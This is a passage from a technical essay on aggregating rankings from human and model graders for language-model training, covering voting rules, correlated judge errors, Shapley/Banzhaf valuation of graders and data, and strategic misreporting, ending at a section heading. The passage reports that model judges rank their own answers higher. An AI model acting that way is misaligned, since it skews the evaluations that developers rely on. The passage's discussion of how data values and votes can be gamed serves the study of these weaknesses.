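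These graders are very noisy. Any two of them would agree on only about 52% of pairs, whereas InstructGPT's graders agreed on 72.6%. For three responses, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a φ of about 0.26. At that value, plurality's ratio for the top pair is slightly better than Borda's, at 0.70 against 0.67, but plurality needs nearly five times as many graders as Borda for the lower pair. The Shapley weights need about a quarter more graders than Borda for that pair. Top-heavy weights therefore lose little reliability at the top of the order and more below it, which matters less to a developer who only wants to pick the preferred response than to one who also needs the rest of the order.

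### How many rankings each rule needs

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that, under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer rankings to recover the whole true order than the Kemeny rule with random tie-breaking. The probability of a profile falls by a factor of φ for each disagreement between the graders and the true order, so the order with the fewest disagreements, which the Kemeny rule picks, is the one that makes the profile most likely.

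The Kemeny rule belongs to a family of rules that return the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities form one. For every rule in this family, the number of rankings needed to recover the true order grows only with the logarithm of m/ε, where m is the number of responses and ε is the acceptable chance of error. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given pair falls exponentially as graders are added, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of m, so a much longer list needs only a modest increase in graders. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah also proved that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth.

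Plurality needs a number of rankings that grows at least exponentially with m, because the worst responses almost never come first. With nine responses and φ = 0.7, the eighth-best comes first in 2.6% of rankings and the ninth in 1.8%. Plurality would need about 2,000 graders to order those two correctly with 95% probability, while a majority vote between them would need about 84. The number needed for a majority vote is the same for any two neighbours in the true order, however long the list is, because a grader orders neighbours correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ).

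Borda falls between the two. For positional rules in which every place is worth more than the next, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah give an upper limit proportional to

(largest step / smallest step)² × m² × ln(m/ε).

Borda's steps are equal, so its upper limit on the number of rankings needed is the lowest. With nine responses, the largest step is 8 times the smallest under the Shapley weights and 128 times under the Banzhaf weights, which makes their limits 64 and about 16,000 times Borda's. This suggests that Banzhaf weights are a poor choice for ordering long lists, although these are upper limits and either rule may need fewer rankings.

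The result doesn't cover plurality or any other rule in which some places are worth the same. One example is *k-approval*, under which each grader gives one point to each of k responses. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, found that k-approval needs exponentially many graders whatever k is, but only polynomially many if each grader approves a random number of responses. If every number from 1 to m − 1 is equally likely, a response in place j gets a point with probability (m − j)/(m − 1), so the average points are Borda weights. A developer can therefore approximate a Borda count without asking graders for full rankings.

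### The most likely order and the most likely winner

The best rule for recovering the whole order isn't always the best for finding the top response. Suppose the five graders in the running example follow the Mallows model with φ = 0.7, and every true order was equally likely beforehand. The most likely true order is then the Kemeny order, A, B, C, D, with a probability of 25%. But B is more likely than A to be the best response, by 44% to 39%, because B's 44% is spread over several orders, each less likely than A, B, C, D.

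A becomes the more likely winner if φ is below about 0.62, meaning that graders order neighbouring responses correctly at least about 62% of the time. The best-fitting value for the five rankings is about 0.43, which makes A the more likely winner by 59% to 38%. But five rankings are too few to estimate φ well, and the Mallows model may not suit this profile at all, since nearly all the disagreement is about A.

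Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, proved that when graders are noisy enough, the response with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be the best. They extended a result of Young's to sets of responses, showing that the k responses with the highest Borda scores are the set most likely to contain the best response and the set most likely to be the true top k.

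The proof adds up the probabilities of all the orders that put a given response, A, first. When φ is close to 1, the probability of the graders' rankings under an order falls almost linearly with the number of disagreements between the rankings and that order. Exactly half of the orders that put A first have B above C, so the graders' comparisons of B and C cancel out, as do their comparisons of every other pair that doesn't include A. Only the comparisons that include A remain, and the number A wins is its Borda score.

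The proof covers only graders who are very close to guessing. With five graders and four responses, φ must be within about one billionth of 1. The practical case for Borda therefore depends on simulations. With ten voters, ten alternatives and p = 0.55, Borda found the best alternative far more often than the Kemeny rule, plurality or k-approval, and did almost as well as any method could. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller because most of the methods did well.

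Procaccia, Reddi and Shah also considered finding the top k responses in the correct order. When graders are very noisy, the best rule is Borda if k is 1, Kemeny if k is m, the total number of responses, and one of a series of other rules for values in between. Using Borda to choose a preferred response and Kemeny to rank the whole list can therefore be consistent, even if the two disagree about the winner.

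### Borda in peer grading

In large online courses, students sometimes grade one another by ranking a few exam papers each. The organiser must then combine thousands of short rankings of different papers, as a developer must when each grader sees only some of the responses. An early result from *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014) is that if each student ranks k papers correctly, Borda is expected to recover the true order of all but a share of pairs on the order of 1/k. The proof leaves a large constant in front of 1/k, so the result gives little indication of how accurate Borda would be with six papers per student.

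To get more precise results, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016), in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, assumed an unlimited number of students. They compared all the rules that order papers by the list of places each received. Borda is the best of these rules if students make no mistakes. The other papers in a ranking are random draws from the whole class, so a paper's place shows how many random opponents it beat. Its total number of wins therefore captures all the information in its places about its quality.

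When graders make mistakes, two papers with similar Borda scores can deserve different treatment. Suppose one paper gets places 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6, while another gets 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Borda puts the second ahead by 27 points to 26. But the first may be an excellent paper that had two bad graders, while the second is probably just above average. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris therefore computed the best rule for several kinds of grading error. Borda was never the best rule for imperfect graders, but it always came extremely close.

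In the same work, 136 students on a computational complexity course each ranked six invented exam papers with a known correct order. They put the best paper first 46% of the time and the worst paper last 52% of the time, but put the third-best and fourth-best in the right place only about a quarter of the time. Papers at either end are easier to place, partly because mistakes can move them in only one direction, but that doesn't explain why last place was at least as accurate as first. The students showed no sign of taking less care at the bottom of the ranking, although carelessness over the lower places is one argument for top-heavy weights. Paid graders who compare similar responses might behave differently, because these papers differed clearly in quality and the students were earning a bonus grade.

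### Results with model graders

Experiments with model graders can't usually compare a combined ranking with a known true order, so they compare it with human preferences. In the peer-ranking experiment in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, the judges were six OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the reference was their own ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers. On the main set of questions, the Kemeny rule had the highest average Pearson correlation with the human ranking, at 0.367, against 0.302 for Borda and 0.313 for the best single judge. On Kendall's tau, which measures agreement on pairs, Dodgson's rule came first with 0.370, followed by Kemeny with 0.362 and Borda with 0.348. (Dodgson's rule favours the candidate that needs the fewest swaps in the rankings to become a Condorcet winner.)

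These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the Pearson correlations across questions, which was about 0.53 for both Kemeny and Borda. The human ranking also reflects the models' overall standing, so a rule that correctly ranked a strong model low for a bad answer to one question would score lower. The results support combining judges more clearly than they support choosing Kemeny over Borda.

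Models tended to favour their own answers, so the experiment also tested a kind of error that differs between judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average place of 3.02 out of six, while the other models gave it 3.93. When *LLMs Judge Themselves* combined the rankings with the Kemeny rule, Haiku's average place was 3.98 with its own votes included and 4.02 without them. The rule corrected this bias less fully for one version of GPT-4o, whose average place was 2.40 with its own votes and 2.71 without them.

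Judges don't always rank every response, and the exact Kemeny order is slow to compute for long lists. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) approximates the Kemeny order by giving each competitor a score and replacing the 0-or-1 count for each disagreement with a smooth curve that a computer can minimise step by step. Across 865 profiles from a public archive, the resulting orders differed from the exact Kemeny order on at most 4.3% of pairs on average. In simulated tournaments with noisy results, the method recovered the true order better than several alternatives when at least 59% of the data was missing.

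### Choosing a rule by splitting the panel

Without a true order to check against, a developer can still test whether a rule gives stable results. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose randomly splitting the graders into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both, and choosing the rule whose two orders disagree least on average. They took the idea partly from conference peer review. In experiments at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2014 and 2021, two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed on more than half of those accepted.

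Some useless rules would pass this test, such as one that always returns the same order. Berker and colleagues exclude that rule by considering only rules that treat all items alike and all graders alike. A rule that always declares a tie would still qualify, so they count a tied pair as half a disagreement.

When the graders in the five-grader profile are split into two groups, with every possible split equally likely, the groups' orders disagree on an average of 2.03 of the six pairs under Borda, 2.06 under the Shapley weights and 2.63 under plurality. Plurality does worst largely because it leaves so many ties in small groups. Using this method, we would therefore choose Borda, and B would win. But the margin over the Shapley weights, which would make A the winner, is far too small to decide between the two rules with only five graders.

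Berker and colleagues found that, on data simulated from known noise models, their method chose the rule most likely to recover the true order when that rule was among the candidates. This makes the method useful for developers who don't know what kinds of mistakes their graders make. But agreement between the two groups of graders is evidence of accuracy only if the groups make different mistakes. If every grader prefers longer responses regardless of quality, both groups will rank the longer ones first, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

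### Errors that graders share

All the sample sizes above assume that graders make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

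effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and r = 0.39, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using judges from different developers barely helped, because they shared almost as many errors as judges from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

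Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also had the judges choose the better of two responses, which is closer to how a developer would use them. On that task, the panel was worth 1.99 votes and chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for independent judges. The study didn't test full rankings, and newer models may make different mistakes.

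Correlation limits what a larger panel can achieve. If the graders in the three-response example were correlated to the same degree, nine of them would have about a 60% chance of putting X above Y under Borda, compared with 69% if they were independent. Ninety-five independent graders would have a 95% chance, but correlated graders would not exceed about 61%, however many the developer added.

Kohli found that established methods of combining the votes, including giving more accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A less stable method closed 21% of it on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. The underlying problem is that a rule uses only the rankings. Suppose four of five graders put the longer response first on one prompt because it is better, and four of five do so on another because they are biased towards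 length. The two sets of rankings are identical, so any rule must treat them the same way and will be wrong on one of the prompts.

Some theoretical work drops the assumption that errors are independent. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka) models voters who influence one another, and *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick) allows the errors to be as harmful as possible. In the second case, the accuracy a rule can guarantee depends on the average accuracy of the votes, so adding voters with the same average accuracy can't keep raising it.

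To detect a shared error, a developer needs information from outside the rankings, such as responses whose quality is already known. Reducing the error requires graders who make different mistakes. By Kohli's formula, lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Adding judges at the original correlation could not achieve this, no matter how many were added.

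## Using semivalues to weight graders and data

Semivalues can rank responses by treating them as the players in a cooperative game. The same formulas apply when the players are graders or training data points. Each value then measures how much a grader or data point affects a result, and a developer can use the values to weight or pay graders, or to decide which data to keep.

Some of these values measure *influence*, which is how often a grader changes the result, while others measure *quality*, which is how much a grader or dataset improves the result. A grader who often overturns good decisions has high influence but low quality.

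### How often a grader changes the result

Suppose three graders choose between two responses by weighted majority vote, and the developer gives them weights of 3, 2 and 2 because the first seems more trustworthy. A majority is 4 of the 7 votes, so any two graders can outvote the third. Let a coalition be worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 if it doesn't. A grader adds 1 to a coalition of the other graders only if that coalition has exactly one member, as two of the four possible coalitions do. Each grader's Banzhaf index is therefore 1/2. If the graders arrive in a random order, the second to arrive always completes the majority. Each grader is equally likely to be second, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index (the Shapley value of a voting game) of 1/3.

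The first grader has 43% of the weight but no more influence than any other grader. Raising its weight to 5 would let it decide every vote alone. Extra weight would have a more gradual effect if the developer trained on the weighted share of graders who prefer each response, rather than only the majority's choice.

With three or more responses, influence also depends on the rule. In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020) extend both indices to this case. They replace one voter's ranking with a different one at random and check whether the winner changes. A voter's influence is the probability of a change, divided by the same probability for a dictator. The figures below use weights of 6, 5 and 3, where any two voters again form a majority, and assume that all rankings are equally likely and independent. The Copeland rule picks the response that beats the most others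 by majority.

| Responses and rule | Weight 6 | Weight 5 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, any of these rules | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three, Copeland | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Three, plurality | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Three, Borda | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Under plurality, the heaviest grader's favourite wins unless the other two graders agree on a different one. The other two have different favourites two thirds of the time with three responses and four fifths of the time with five, so the heaviest grader's influence rises from 2/3 to 4/5. A developer who adds responses to a plurality vote therefore gives the heaviest grader more influence without changing any weights.

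Borda matches influence to weight most closely in this example. The differences between each voter's share of the weight and its share of the influence add up to 2.7 percentage points under Borda, 14.3 under plurality and 23.8 under Copeland. Kurz and colleagues found that Borda also came closest for most other ways of dividing the weight among three voters.

The choice of rule can matter more than a change of weights. The International Monetary Fund changed its members' voting weights in 2016. Kurz and colleagues compared how that change and switching between plurality, a runoff and Copeland each affected influence. Switching the rule made the larger difference for 20 of the 24 members of the Fund's Executive Board.

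Real graders' rankings are neither equally likely nor independent, so these figures describe the voting system rather than any particular panel. To see which graders affected the result on an actual profile, a developer can remove one grader at a time and recount. On the five-grader profile, B wins the Borda count by 11 to 9. Without grader 4, A would win by 9 to 8, and without grader 5 the two would tie. Removing any one of graders 1 to 3 would increase B's lead. Under plurality, A wins whichever grader is removed.

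### Credit for correct votes

If the developer knows which response is correct, the same approach can measure quality. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) defines a game in which a coalition's value is the probability that its plurality vote is correct, with ties broken at random. The empty coalition has value 0.

Suppose that five graders choose between two responses, and three choose correctly. In most coalitions, one more correct vote makes no difference. It adds 1/2 if it creates or breaks a tie, and 1 if the coalition was empty. For n graders, of whom c are correct and w are wrong, the Banzhaf values are:

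- for a correct grader, (C(n, w) + 1)/2ⁿ
- for a wrong grader, −(C(n, c) − 1)/2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k graders from n. When three of the five graders are correct, each correct grader gets 11/32 (0.34) and each wrong one gets −9/32 (−0.28). The corresponding Shapley values are 0.47 and −0.20, which add up to 1 across the five graders because the full panel is right.

If all five graders are correct, each gets a Banzhaf value of 0.06, while a grader who is right when the other four are wrong gets 0.19. Ordinary accuracy would count both correct answers equally. The difference is useful when graders make correlated mistakes. Removing one grader at a time would miss much of it, because no single removal changes the outcome of a unanimous or four-to-one vote.

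These formulas avoid checking every coalition, and 30 graders can form more than a billion. Votes among more than two options have no such simple formula, but Sarpe and colleagues give exact methods whose running time grows linearly with the number of graders for Banzhaf and cubically for Shapley. Their methods require known correct answers and give every vote equal weight, so they suit a test on responses of known quality better than a panel whose graders already have different weights.

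### Training with and without a data source

Developers often care more about how a grader's data affects the trained model than about the grader's votes. *Data valuation* treats data points, datasets or graders as players. A coalition's worth is the performance of a model trained only on that coalition's data, and the function that assigns these worths is called the *utility function*.

Suppose a model scores 50 on some test before training, 60 after training on grader 1's preference pairs, 58 after training on grader 2's and 62 after training on both. Grader 1's data adds 10 points on its own and 4 when grader 2's is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Grader 2's data adds 8 and 2, for a value of 5. The two values add up to the 12-point gain from training on both.

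Weighting n graders takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs, which is three for two graders and 511 for nine. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces this to n runs for DPO and related algorithms.

They define the model for a coalition by training on its sources one after another, using the model from each stage as the frozen copy, or reference, for the next. The loss depends only on changes relative to the reference. If training reaches the best possible fit, each source therefore changes the relative probabilities of two responses by the same factor, whichever sources came before. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce A and B. If one source alone triples the odds of A over B and another alone halves them, the two together give odds of 3 to 2. In general, for a coalition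 S and up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt,

log π_S = log π₀ + Σ (log πᵢ − log π₀),

where π₀ is the original model's probability for a response, πᵢ is its probability after training on source i alone, and the sum runs over the sources in S. The developer trains one model per source and calculates the rest.

The proof assumes that the data determine the relative scores of all responses to a prompt, which one preference pair per prompt can't do. Real training also falls short of the best possible fit. Tamine and colleagues therefore tested the shortcut on four small language models, using nine groups of UltraFeedback prompts as the sources. They mostly used *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the model towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses. In every test, the calculated results differed from those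 of a sequentially trained model by at most twice the typical difference between training runs with different random seeds. This is encouraging, but they checked only three of the 511 combinations of sources for each model.

Most developers train on all their data at once, so the values also depend on whether sequential training gives a similar model. On the smallest of the four models, the two procedures led to different preferred responses in 1.3% of test pairs with three sources and 3.0% with all nine. The shortcut also can't generate text, so Tamine and colleagues valued the sources by having the original model write 16 responses to each prompt, calculating the preferred response for each coalition, and scoring it with a reward model.

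A developer could use the same method with each grader as a source. If the developer uses IPO with all six pairs from a grader's ranking of four responses, the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. Adding these scores across a coalition of graders gives its Borda count, so the model calculated for all five graders in the running example would shift most towards B. The method reduces the computation needed to value graders, but it combines their rankings by its own rule.

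### Estimating each judge's reliability

Other methods estimate reliability directly, without asking what would happen if a judge were absent. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that judge k prefers i to j becomes

σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where γₖ is positive and measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between good and bad. If i's score is 1 higher than j's, a judge with γ = 2 prefers i 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the scores and the judges' γ values together, from comparisons alone, and gives less weight to judges whose choices look random.

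In simulations where judges differed in this way, the 95% confidence intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model narrowed as data accumulated but stayed centred on biased scores, so they contained the true scores less and less often. The intervals from the judge-aware model contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues generated the data from their own model, so the test favoured it.

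They also warn that γ measures agreement with the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness. On the five-grader profile, the best fit gives almost all the weight to graders 1 to 3, because their rankings are identical, and puts A first. This result is sensible if graders 4 and 5 were careless, but not if A offends them or if graders 1 to 3 share a bias.

Human labels can provide an outside check on graders. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a separate predictor for each of ten judge models. Each predictor uses features such as a text's length, readability and topic to estimate whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. For each text, they then select the judges with the highest predicted reliability and average their scores, weighted by that reliability. They report that this method agrees with human judgements more closely than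 single judges or fixed panels do. It accounts for judges being better at scoring some texts than others, but it needs expert scores for training, and its weights reflect whatever standard those experts used.

Direct estimates and semivalues measure different things. Suppose two excellent graders always submit identical rankings, and the second copy of the data adds nothing to the trained model. A direct method rates both graders as highly reliable. The Shapley value divides the credit between them, and removing either one alone changes nothing. A developer who dropped both because their values were low would lose good data, so a low value is a reason to test removing a grader but doesn't prove that the grader is poor.

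### The choice of utility function

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that the main weakness of data values is the utility function. Developers normally choose how to train on the full dataset and how to pick the best model, but to compute a semivalue they must also assign a worth to every subset. Diehl and Wilson examine several choices that developers could reasonably make in different ways.

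The developer has to decide how to treat small coalitions. A standard regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for a coalition of 80 records, so the developer has to simplify the model, use another method or treat the coalition as worthless. OpenDataVal, a public software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five data points by default.

The developer also has to choose the scale of the score. Mean squared error and its square root always give the same best model, but they can rank contributions differently. If one data point reduces the squared error from 100 to 81 and another reduces it from 16 to 4, the first contributes more on the squared scale (19 versus 12), but the second contributes more after taking square roots (2 versus 1). For classification, the developer must also decide how bad a false positive is compared with a missed positive.

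Diehl and Wilson changed one of these choices at a time on three classification and two regression datasets, and most data points' ranks shifted noticeably. Under a filter that drops the bottom tenth of the data, between 2% and 5% of points were kept under some choices and dropped under others. The filter drops only 10% of points, so if 5% of all points are dropped under exactly one of two utility functions, a quarter of the points dropped under each function are kept under the other.

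Payouts were even less stable. On a credit dataset, changing the treatment of small coalitions could raise the median data point's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times.

The Banzhaf ranks were much steadier when the treatment of small coalitions changed, because Banzhaf gives these coalitions little weight. With 100 data points, coalitions of fewer than ten other points get 10% of the Shapley weight but less than a trillionth of the Banzhaf weight. But changing the scale or the penalty for errors alters the worth of coalitions of every size, including the medium-sized ones that get most of the Banzhaf weight. Under those changes, the Banzhaf ranks were about as unstable as the Shapley ranks.

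Banzhaf's advantage mostly disappears on a small panel. With five graders, coalitions of at most one other grader get 31% of the weight under Banzhaf and 40% under Shapley.

Banzhaf can also be less stable than Shapley when the performance measure changes. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Heymann and colleagues, 2025) compares data rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on recall, the share of positive cases a model finds. On one dataset, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 under Shapley but 0.01 under Banzhaf, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. On another dataset, rankings based on accuracy and on a different standard measure had a correlation of at least 0.98 under both semivalues. A developer therefore can't tell from the semivalue alone whether the choice of measure will matter.

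Suppose the developer combines each coalition's rankings in the five-grader profile by Borda and tests whether the winner is good. If A counts as good, graders 1 to 3 get positive values and graders 4 and 5 get negative ones. If B counts as good instead, grader 4 gets the highest value. The developer can't use these values to decide between A and B, because choosing the test already meant choosing between them.

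This freedom also lets whoever computes the values favour particular contributors. Diehl and Wilson show that this need not take much extra computation. Someone who has estimated a favoured group's average contribution at each coalition size can reuse those estimates to compare many cut-offs for small coalitions. Favouring the group by changing the cost of errors is even easier. They measure a classifier's benefit as its true positive rate minus a multiple of its false positive rate. By linearity, the group's total value is a fixed number minus the multiple times another fixed number, so the best defensible multiple for the group is always at one end of the allowed range.

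### Noise and the case for semivalues

Much of this criticism would apply to any method that judges data by its results, since every such method needs a standard for good results. Once the developer has chosen a standard, semivalues always give the same value to two players who contribute equally to every coalition. They also account for overlap between contributions, which scoring each grader separately doesn't.

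Banzhaf has a further advantage when training is random and the same data gives a slightly different score each time. Wang and Jia, who proposed *Data Banzhaf* in 2023, found that it can be more robust to this noise, as Tamine and colleagues note in their work on preference data. Bubboloni and Moretti's formula for comparing two players helps explain why. The formula's weights always add up to 1, so if every coalition's score has independent noise of the same size, the difference between two players' values is least noisy when the weights are equal, as they are under Banzhaf. The variance of the noise is a third higher under Shapley than under Banzhaf with five players, and nearly five times as high with nine.

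Less noise doesn't always make the order more reliable, because the differences between players may be smaller too. If data helps most when there is little of it, Shapley's extra weight on small coalitions may make good and bad sources easier to tell apart. The calculation also doesn't apply to the shortcut for preference data, where a poorly trained model for one source affects every coalition that includes that source. Robustness to random noise doesn't protect against a change of measure, as the correlation of 0.01 shows.

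A developer can reduce the arbitrariness by computing the values under several reasonable utility functions. With the shortcut, this takes much less computation because a new utility function requires no new training. Tamine and colleagues used the same nine single-source models to value their sources under three reward models. The results were broadly consistent, but two chat datasets, ShareGPT and UltraChat, differed in value from the other sources under one of the reward models. A cautious developer might drop only data that ranks low under every reasonable utility function.

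Payments are harder to handle this way, because each grader has to receive one amount. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreeing on the utility function with the people affected, or recording how it was chosen. Agreeing on it before anyone computes the values would make it harder to pick a version that favours a particular grader.

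## When a grader gains by misreporting

Graders who share a bias distort a combined ranking unintentionally, but a grader can also distort it on purpose by submitting a ranking they don't believe. Graders who are paid by the hour and never see the finished model have little reason to do this, but a grader who cares how the model behaves may. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of graders who misreport their preferences so that a language model reinforces narratives they favour.

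A rule is *strategyproof* if no grader ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others submit. Two misreports are especially common. *Burying* means ranking a strong rival to the grader's favourite lower than the grader believes it deserves. *Compromising* means ranking an acceptable response above the grader's true favourite to stop a worse one from winning.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

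In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any rule is strategyproof. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, gives the theorem in this form. If there are at least three alternatives, no rule for choosing a single winner has all three of these properties:

- Any alternative can win, given the right rankings.
- No single voter always determines the winner.
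- The rule is strategyproof.

The theorem covers rules that accept every possible ranking and don't use randomness. A developer can get a strategyproof rule by giving up one of the other two properties, but the results are poor. If grader 1 alone picks the winner, nobody has a reason to misreport, but the rule ignores the other four rankings. If the developer decides in advance that only A or B can win and lets the majority choose between them, again nobody has a reason to misreport, but C and D can't win even if everyone prefers them. When there are only two responses, majority vote has all three properties, because a false report can only help the response that the grader likes less.

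The theorem guarantees that some grader can gain on some profile, but not that this happens often. On the five-grader profile, nobody can gain under the Kemeny rule. Graders 1 to 3 are a majority and submit the same ranking, so the Kemeny order is their ranking whatever graders 4 and 5 report. The drawback is that graders 4 and 5 have no influence on the result, even when they report honestly.

### Two misreports on the five-grader profile

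Under Borda, B beats A by 11 points to 9. Graders 1 to 3 would prefer A to win, but they already rank it first, so they can only help it by taking points away from B. The table shows what happens when one or two of them do so.

| Graders who misreport | Reported ranking | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 | 11 | 8 | 2 | B |
| One | A, C, D, B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | A, B and C tie |
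| One | A, D, C, B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Two | A, D, C, B | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | A |
| Two | A, C, D, B | 9 | 7 | 10 | 4 | C |

The last two rows differ only in where the graders put C and D, which they may have regarded as filler. The points taken from B must go to other outputs. D starts too far behind to win with the extra points, but C wins with them, and the two graders like C less than B.

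Burying can also backfire if other graders expect it. If two graders report A, D, C, B, then B cannot win, and grader 4, who ranks A last, would rather have C. By putting C first and B second, grader 4 ties C with A at 9 points. The two graders now face a coin toss between their first and third choices. Had they not buried B, their second choice, it would have been certain to win.

With Shapley or Banzhaf weights from the best-of-set game, A wins when everyone reports honestly, so graders 1 to 3 have nothing to gain by burying B. Grader 5 now has a reason to misreport, because their true ranking is C, B, D, A, which puts the winner last. C is too far behind to win, but if grader 5 ranks B first and C second, B beats A by 7.42 to 6.75 under Shapley and by 6.38 to 5.88 under Banzhaf. The same switch fails under plurality, because it gives B only two first places against A's three.

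### How the weights decide which misreport pays

Let x again be the value of second place when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. A grader who buries a rival by moving it from second place to last lowers its total by x. A grader who compromises by moving a response from second place to first raises its total by 1 − x, which is the rule's top-heaviness. These two amounts always add up to 1, so a developer who lowers x to make burying less effective makes compromising more effective by the same amount.

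On the five-grader profile, one grader can change the winner from A to B by compromising if the top-heaviness is between 1/2 and 2/3. One grader can change the winner from B to A by burying if the top-heaviness is between 1/3 and 1/2 and third place is worth little enough that C stays behind. Under Borda (top-heaviness 1/3) and Dowdall (2/3), one grader can force a tie but not a win.

The balance between the two misreports also depends on the number of responses. The next table shows how much weight one grader can take from a rival by moving it from second place to last, as a share of the gap between first-place and last-place weight.

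| Rule | 3 responses | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Shapley | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Banzhaf | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With nine responses, a grader who buries a rival under Borda takes 7 points from it, which almost cancels the 8 points it gets from another grader who ranks it first. Longer lists therefore make Borda more vulnerable to burying. They do the same to the Shapley and Banzhaf weights, but less strongly. Plurality is immune to burying however long the list is, but it makes compromising as effective as possible.

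### How many graders a manipulation needs

Pritchard, Reyhani and Wilson, in *Power Measures Derived from the Sequential Query Process*, measure manipulability by how many voters an outsider would have to question to find a group who could all get a better result by misreporting. They consider an election safer when this number is higher. The outsider knows how many voters hold each ranking but not which voters hold it, and questions them one at a time in random order.

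In their example, two of four voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, b, a. First place is worth 1 point, second place α and third place nothing. The group that can gain depends on α:

- If α is below 1/3, a wins and only the c, b, a voter can gain, by compromising on b. The outsider needs 2.5 questions on average.
- If α is between 1/3 and 1/2, the b, a, c voter can gain too, by burying a. The average falls to 1.67.
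- If α is above 1/2, b wins the honest count, and either of the a, b, c voters can make a win by burying b. The average is again 1.67.

One voter is enough in every case, so the size of the smallest successful group does not distinguish the rules. If we count questions instead, the steepest weights are safest on this profile.

In the five-grader profile, whether Borda is safer than Shapley or Banzhaf weights depends on how we measure safety. Under Shapley or Banzhaf weights, only grader 5 can change the result to their own advantage, and an outsider would need three questions on average to find them. Under Borda, any two of graders 1 to 3 can make A win outright, and finding two of them also takes three questions on average. Borda is therefore safer if we count the graders needed, but no safer if we count the questions. If a tie counts as a success, Borda is less safe than Shapley, because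 any one of graders 1 to 3 can force a tie, and finding one of them takes only 1.5 questions on average. Under plurality and the Kemeny rule, no group of graders in this profile can gain by misreporting.

Plurality's good result here doesn't hold in general. In the example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, Rubio's supporters could have made Kasich beat Trump by voting for Kasich. Voters often have this kind of reason to abandon their favorite candidate under plurality.

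Pritchard and colleagues also show that their measure is related to semivalues. Dividing the average number of questions by one more than the number of voters and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that a random group contains a successful group, if every group size from zero to the whole electorate is equally likely. This probability is 1/2 when one of the four voters can gain and 2/3 when either of two can. If a coin toss decides whether each voter joins the group, as in the Banzhaf value, the probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4. Developers who want a single number for manipulability therefore have to choose how to weight group sizes, just as they do when valuing graders.

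### Misreporting to change the whole order

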